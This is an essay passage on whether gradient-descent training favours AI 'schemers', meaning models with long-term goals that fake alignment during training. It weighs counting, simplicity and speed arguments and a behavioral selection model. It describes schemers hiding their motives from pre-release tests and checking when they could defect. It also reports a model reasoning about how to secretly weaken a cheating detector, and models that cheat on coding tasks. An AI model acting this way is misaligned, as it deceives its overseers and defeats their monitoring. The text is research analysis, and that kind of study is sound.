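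None of these points favours either gradient descent or guess-and-check. If goals without time limits are simpler, they should also be common in random draws. Rewards for long tasks change which models fit the training data under either method.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), the transcript of a talk by Evan Hubinger, gives an argument that is specific to gradient descent. It assumes a complex task and training varied enough that every model that does well must understand what the developers want. Hubinger expects a model's knowledge of the world to improve faster than its goals. At some point, the model knows what training rewards but still acts on rough proxies, such as an unreliable detector for gold coins. Gradient descent can close this gap in several ways:

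- It can perfect the proxies one by one, which brings smaller and smaller gains.
- It can replace them with a pointer to the model's own knowledge of what the developers want. The pointer may be slightly wrong, as when a duckling follows the first thing it sees instead of its mother.
- It can extend the proxies into long-term goals. The model's existing reasoning then leads it to behave well in training, whatever the proxies are.

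Hubinger considers the last change the shortest and most rewarding. If he is right, gradient descent might produce long-term goals more often than a random draw would. Carlsmith objects that each small step of the change has to increase reward, and it isn't clear that it would. Earlier training also leaves the model near the intended goal. If an agent wants round gold objects in the current episode, narrowing that goal to gold coins may be as small a change as extending it to all of time.

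Pretraining may also favour longer horizons. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode reward?* (2026) points out that texts usually refer to an AI by its model name, as if all the running copies were one individual. A model that seeks reward for "itself" might therefore start reinforcement learning already caring about every copy that shares its weights. This affects the comparison with a random draw only through the starting point, and a fair draw would also have to start near the pretrained weights, as noted earlier for fine-tuning.

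### The counting argument and the overfitting parallel

The best-known argument for expecting training to produce schemers is that there are so many possible schemers. Hubinger compares three kinds of model that behave equally well in training. The first has exactly the goal its developers intended, and there is essentially one way to have that goal. The second wants to find out what the developers want and do it, and there are several ways to specify "what the developers want" in its goal. The third, the schemer, can have almost any goal, as long as it is long-term and gives the model a reason to behave well in training.

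Carlsmith distinguishes a strict version of the argument from a hazy one. In the strict version, schemers outnumber other models, so SGD will probably select one. In the hazy version, a model could become a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight, but only if there is no reason to think training avoids it. Carlsmith prefers the hazy version but concedes that it is "not especially principled", and in the report's summary describes it as a move towards agnosticism rather than a conviction about which models SGD favours.

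Belrose and Pope reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. Far more functions memorise the training data than generalise from it, as in the four-digit addition example earlier, yet trained networks generalise. The argument also implies that larger networks should do worse because they can express more bad functions, but wider networks usually generalise better. Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favour one. Its answers depend on how we divide up the outcomes, as with the random chords described earlier.

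Belrose and Pope also question whether a trained network has a separate "goal" to count. On their view, a network is a collection of learned responses, and people ascribe a goal to it when that summarises its behaviour well. Even an explicit internal objective might not lead a network to pursue it coherently over the long term. In their example, a hospital system uses a language model to generate many operation plans and picks the one that a classifier rates least likely to lead to a lawsuit. Searching through more plans would tend to find odd ones that exploit the classifier, such as cleaning the operating room forever instead of operating. It would not find a plot to blackmail the hospital's managers, because nothing like that distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the classifier's training data. Belrose and Pope put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1%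 or less.

In the discussion below their essay, one commenter replies that counting and simplicity arguments are essentially the same. Short programs get most of the probability in the draw over programs described earlier, so counting programs this way predicts that networks will generalise. The count can still favour schemers if "any long-term goal" takes fewer bits to specify than "exactly what the developers want". If the commenter is right, the overfitting parallel refutes a count over functions but not a count over programs or weights.

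The parallel is also limited by how overfitting is detected. Researchers know that trained networks rarely overfit badly because overfitted networks fail on held-out examples, but a capable schemer would pass ordinary tests. Good test results are therefore evidence against schemers only if whatever makes networks generalise also works against scheming. Belrose and Pope argue that it does. They say networks are biased towards functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply when it notices a subtle sign that it could escape. They also describe modern networks as ensembles of shallower ones, in which long chains of conditional reasoning would be hard to implement.

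These two points apply to networks in general. Random sampling of ReLU networks also favours smooth functions, and guess-and-check uses the same architecture as training. If Belrose and Pope are right, schemers are rare in random draws too, so gradient descent can make less of a difference.

The discussion also covers a small reinforcement-learning experiment by Langosco and colleagues (2023). An agent trained on video-game levels where the coin was always at the right-hand edge learned to go right instead of seeking the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of the training episodes fixed this, although many strange rules would also have fit the new examples. This result is evidence against expecting arbitrary goals from training. Another participant points out that it doesn't settle what happens with schemers, because an agent that understands training could go after the coin in every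 episode whatever it wanted.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* uses an analogy to show how a selection process differs from a random draw. Of all the DNA sequences that would produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, most would produce blobs of brain, and only a tiny fraction would produce legs. Yet animals with legs evolved many times, because legs helped at each stage. The essay's author accepts that a count is some evidence, but gives it less weight the less it reflects how developers train a system.

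If the counting argument holds for randomly drawn models and gradient descent tends to miss schemers, trained models have shorter goal horizons than random ones. The argument would then support the claim about goal horizon, even though people usually cite it as a reason to fear trained models.

### Simplicity and speed

Hubinger makes the count more precise by dividing a model into knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding good actions, and an objective. If every successful model needs much the same knowledge and procedure, then successful models differ in simplicity only because of their objectives. The intended objective takes more bits to specify as the task becomes more complicated, while a schemer's objective can stay as simple as "gold coins, forever", so on a complex enough task the schemer should be simpler than a model with the intended objective.

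Carlsmith estimates how many weights a model could save by having a simpler objective. Suppose that a model with a trillion weights uses 1% of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million weights, or 0.0001% of the network. But a schemer would still need the concept of honesty to understand what training rewards, so it can't save those weights. It saves only the difference between pointing at a complex concept it already has and pointing at a simpler one. A 50-bit label can distinguish 2⁵⁰ concepts, about a quadrillion. At one weight per bit, the saving is at most about 50 weights, or one twenty-billionth of the network.

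If training strongly favoured simple goals and returned the simplest long-term goal regardless of the path it took, a model trained to collect coins might end up with the goal of maximising hydrogen, which it never encountered as a target. Carlsmith is sceptical of this, and in most accounts of schemers, the goals grow out of training. The example does suggest a way to tell gradient descent apart from guess-and-check. Guess-and-check takes no path, so a randomly drawn schemer's goal would have no reason to be related to what was useful early in training.

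A schemer's simpler goal may save weights, but scheming takes extra reasoning. A schemer has to work out that it should do well in training, and check from time to time whether it could safely defect. If it also sabotages its developers' work, it has to hide the sabotage. Suppose a model can perform 10,000 serial steps per input and needs ten of them to conclude that it should do well in training. That is 0.1% of its serial computation, a thousand times the 0.0001% of weights that a simpler goal saves on a generous estimate. Carlsmith concludes that the speed disadvantage probably outweighs the simplicity benefit, but warns that both could be too small to matter compared with ordinary training choices, such as when to stop. The calculation may also not apply to a model that can remember its decision or reason about it in parallel with its task.

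How strongly training selects against such small inefficiencies could affect the comparison with guess-and-check. Guess-and-check accepts any model that reaches the required score, even a schemer that wastes 0.1% of its computation. Gradient descent keeps adjusting the model for as long as training continues, so it could remove the waste if the waste lowers reward and a series of small improvements can eliminate it.

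Carlsmith also argues, tentatively, that a model whose drives are all close to its task might outperform a schemer of equal ability. He compares two people who stack bricks in a desert for a million years, one because they love stacking bricks and the other for a distant payment that will fund making paperclips. The one who loves the work will probably do it better, because a taste for it comes with many small habits that improve it. Carlsmith gives this argument little weight, since people with purely instrumental motives often do very well.

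Hubinger agrees that a bias towards fast computation counts against schemers but doubts that it will prevent them. The smallest networks just able to fit a translation dataset had the worst test results of any size, which Hubinger takes to suggest that a strong speed bias generalises badly. This evidence is indirect, because a smaller network has fewer weights to specify as well as less computation to do. It also concerns a speed bias that developers might deliberately aim for, while a weak one could matter without anyone aiming for it.

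### The odds in a random draw

A small calculation shows how the number of far goals and the cost of scheming combine. Take one goal that stays within the episode and N far goals that would each lead to scheming. Assume that every goal is equally easy to specify, but that each schemer also needs b bits of extra machinery to reason about training and decide when to defect. Each bit that has to take a particular value halves a solution's volume. The odds that a random draw gives a schemer are therefore

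N × 2⁻ᵇ to 1

With a million far goals and 10 extra bits, the odds are 1,000,000/1,024, or about 977 to 1 in favour of a schemer. With 20 extra bits, the two kinds of model are about equally likely, and with 25 the odds are about 34 to 1 against a schemer.

| Extra machinery | A thousand far goals | A million | A billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 0.98 to 1 | 977 to 1 | 977,000 to 1 |
| 20 bits | 0.001 to 1 | 0.95 to 1 | 954 to 1 |
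| 25 bits | 0.00003 to 1 | 0.03 to 1 | 30 to 1 |

Nobody has measured N or b for any trained model. There may also be many short-horizon solutions. If a thousand of them fit equally well, the odds of 977 to 1 fall to roughly even.

In the formula, the extra machinery that scheming requires (b bits) matters more than the number of goals. Multiplying the number of goals by a thousand offsets only ten bits of machinery. Even 2⁵⁰ goals would offset only 50 bits, less than four 16-bit weights contain. A separate circuit for scheming with a few hundred precisely set weights would therefore outweigh any plausible number of goals. The counting argument works only if b is close to zero. Hubinger in effect assumes this by treating every successful model as sharing the same knowledge and the same procedure for finding good actions. If an ordinary capable model already has everything needed for scheming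 except the goal, the number of goals is decisive. Carlsmith, however, considers it plausible that schemers need additional machinery.

Hubinger measures the size of the problem in bits. If a model is "10 bits underwater", the odds are about 1,000 to 1 against a good outcome, and Hubinger thinks a modest technique such as combining several models might overcome them. At 10,000 bits, developers might have to redesign training fundamentally.

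Gradient descent multiplies these odds by some factor R, which depends on how easily training reaches each kind of solution relative to that solution's volume. The claim about goal horizon is that R is less than 1. The naive stage and the difficulty of building a schemer in small steps would lower R, while Hubinger's short path from proxies to long-term goals would raise it. The claim could be true and still offer little reassurance. If the odds in a random draw were 977 to 1 in favor of schemers and R were a thousandth, trained models would still be schemers about half the time.

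### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Mallen and Shlegeris combined many of these arguments into one framework in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. The framework treats a model as a collection of cognitive patterns, meaning computations that influence what the model does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns behind rewarded actions, so the most influential patterns after training should be those that led the model to act in ways that reinforced them.

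The main example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests its code passes plus a score from a reward model, a network that rates answers. The agent's actions affect the tests and the score, which determine the reward. The reward determines which patterns have influence after deployment, and that influence has long-run consequences. The agent can aim at any point in this causal chain and still earn the maximum reward.

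| Motivation | What it aims at | How far ahead it reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeker | Reward on the current episode | To the end of the episode |
| Influence-seeker | Influence on what the deployed model does | Into deployment |
| Schemer | Something that influence would help to bring about, such as paperclips in the distant future | Possibly without limit |
| Mixture of drives | Several narrow aims, such as passing tests and pleasing the reward model | Depends on the drives |

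Mallen and Shlegeris group reward-seekers and influence-seekers together as fitness-seekers, because both aim at being selected or at something that directly causes it, but influence-seekers look further ahead. If developers honestly offered a model a high reward for harmful behaviour, a reward-seeker would accept even if it knew the developers would then retrain it, while an influence-seeker would decline in order to stay in use.

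All these motivations can fit training equally well, so selection by reward can't determine which one a model ends up with. Mallen and Shlegeris say that depends on what they call implicit priors, which include most of the considerations above. Simplicity favours a single motivation that applies everywhere over a mixture of narrow ones. The large number of possible long-term goals favours schemers over fitness-seekers. Speed favours mixtures most, because they need the least reasoning, and fitness-seekers next. Disuse may turn schemers into reward-seekers.

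They also give a reason why gradient descent might favour broad motivations. In each new training environment, a model with a mixture of narrow drives lacks one that fits. If the model can nevertheless tell which actions would earn reward, training strengthens whatever general motivation makes it choose them. Training therefore strengthens the general motivation in every environment, but each narrow drive only in its own. A broad motivation can still have a short horizon, though. "Get reward on this episode" applies in every environment but concerns only the current episode. Developers may also use so few kinds of reward that one narrow drive for each is enough.

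Goal horizons could even be shorter than an episode. In basic reinforcement learning, training reinforces an action at time t in proportion to its return, a discounted sum of present and later rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives 20 steps later adds only about 1.2 to the return, so an immediate reward of 2 is worth more. A model that cared about the return on its current action would then give little weight to the end of a long episode. Redwood Research notes that language models usually get a single reward at the end, in which case every action has the same return and training can't distinguish such a model from one that seeks reward on the whole episode.

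Mallen and Shlegeris treat the fit of a motivation like the evidence in a Bayesian update, which has to be combined with the prior. They don't expect real models to behave optimally. Many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without ever trying some forms of cheating that would have increased their reward, so their behaviour stays closer to that of the pretrained model. If the details of the training path matter a great deal, the framework loses much of its predictive power. For instance, a model caught cheating a few times early in training may never discover a subtler trick that would have worked.

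After gradient descent, developers select further by testing a model before release and retraining it if they dislike what they find. A reward-seeker has no reason to hide its motives from these tests, but a schemer does, because it wants to be deployed. If the tests can't reliably detect schemers, repeated testing and retraining could lengthen the goal horizons of the models people use, even if gradient descent alone shortens them.

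### What trained models show so far

The direct evidence about how far ahead models' goals reach is mostly isolated examples. Mallen and Shlegeris cite findings that Claude 3 Opus schemes for animal welfare in some contexts and for long-run harmlessness in others, but rarely schemes in general. So training can produce a model that, at least in some settings, acts on values that extend beyond the current conversation. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which a model was motivated to cheat on coding tasks but behaved well in chat, as one would expect from a mixture of drives.

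The 2026 essay on episode reward describes a model that researchers asked to write instructions for a classifier that detects cheating. The model reasoned about how to weaken the classifier without anyone noticing, although nobody would apply the classifier to its current episode. The essay calls this weak evidence of concern beyond the episode, because the researchers had deliberately built the model to cheat. Claude 4.6 Opus, by contrast, occasionally expressed concern about the end of a conversation, which suggests that it partly identified with one running copy of itself rather than with all of them.

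The essay then gives tentative odds for models in the near future, on the assumption that a model seeks reward for its own sake:

| What the model seeks | Credence |
|---|---|
| Reward on the current episode | 55% |
| Reward beyond it, without protecting this goal from training | 20% |
| Reward beyond it, while protecting this goal | 25% |

The reasoning behind the 55% depends partly on how developers will train. When episodes affect one another, caring about other episodes can reduce a model's reward. Suppose several copies of a model work on one codebase and each is rewarded for its own part. A copy that neglects its part to help the others scores lower, so training pushes it towards caring only about its own episode. If episodes are isolated, this pressure largely disappears, and a goal that extends beyond the episode can persist without any scheming. The two goals may also differ little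 inside the network, since both concern reward and differ mainly in what the model counts as itself. Training or experience after deployment could then change one into the other fairly easily.

These odds are a judgement about trained models, as is Belrose and Pope's estimate of 0.1%. None of the works discussed in this section compares the goal horizons of networks trained by gradient descent with those of networks sampled at random. The open questions listed in the essay on episode reward concern only training, including whether a model that loses reward while pursuing a distant goal tends to change the goal or only its strategy.

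A small version of the comparison looks feasible. Researchers could train tiny agents to collect coins in episodes where taking a coin now never affects how many are available later. They could then test the agents in a world where leaving some coins makes more appear after the usual end of an episode, and record how often the agents wait. A volume-sampling method like the Wang–Landau algorithm could supply randomly drawn agents with the same architecture and training score. If the trained agents waited less often than the randomly drawn ones, that would be the first measurement of R, though only for far goals that fit by accident. Agents small enough to sample could not understand that they were in training, so the experiment would provide no evidence about schemers.
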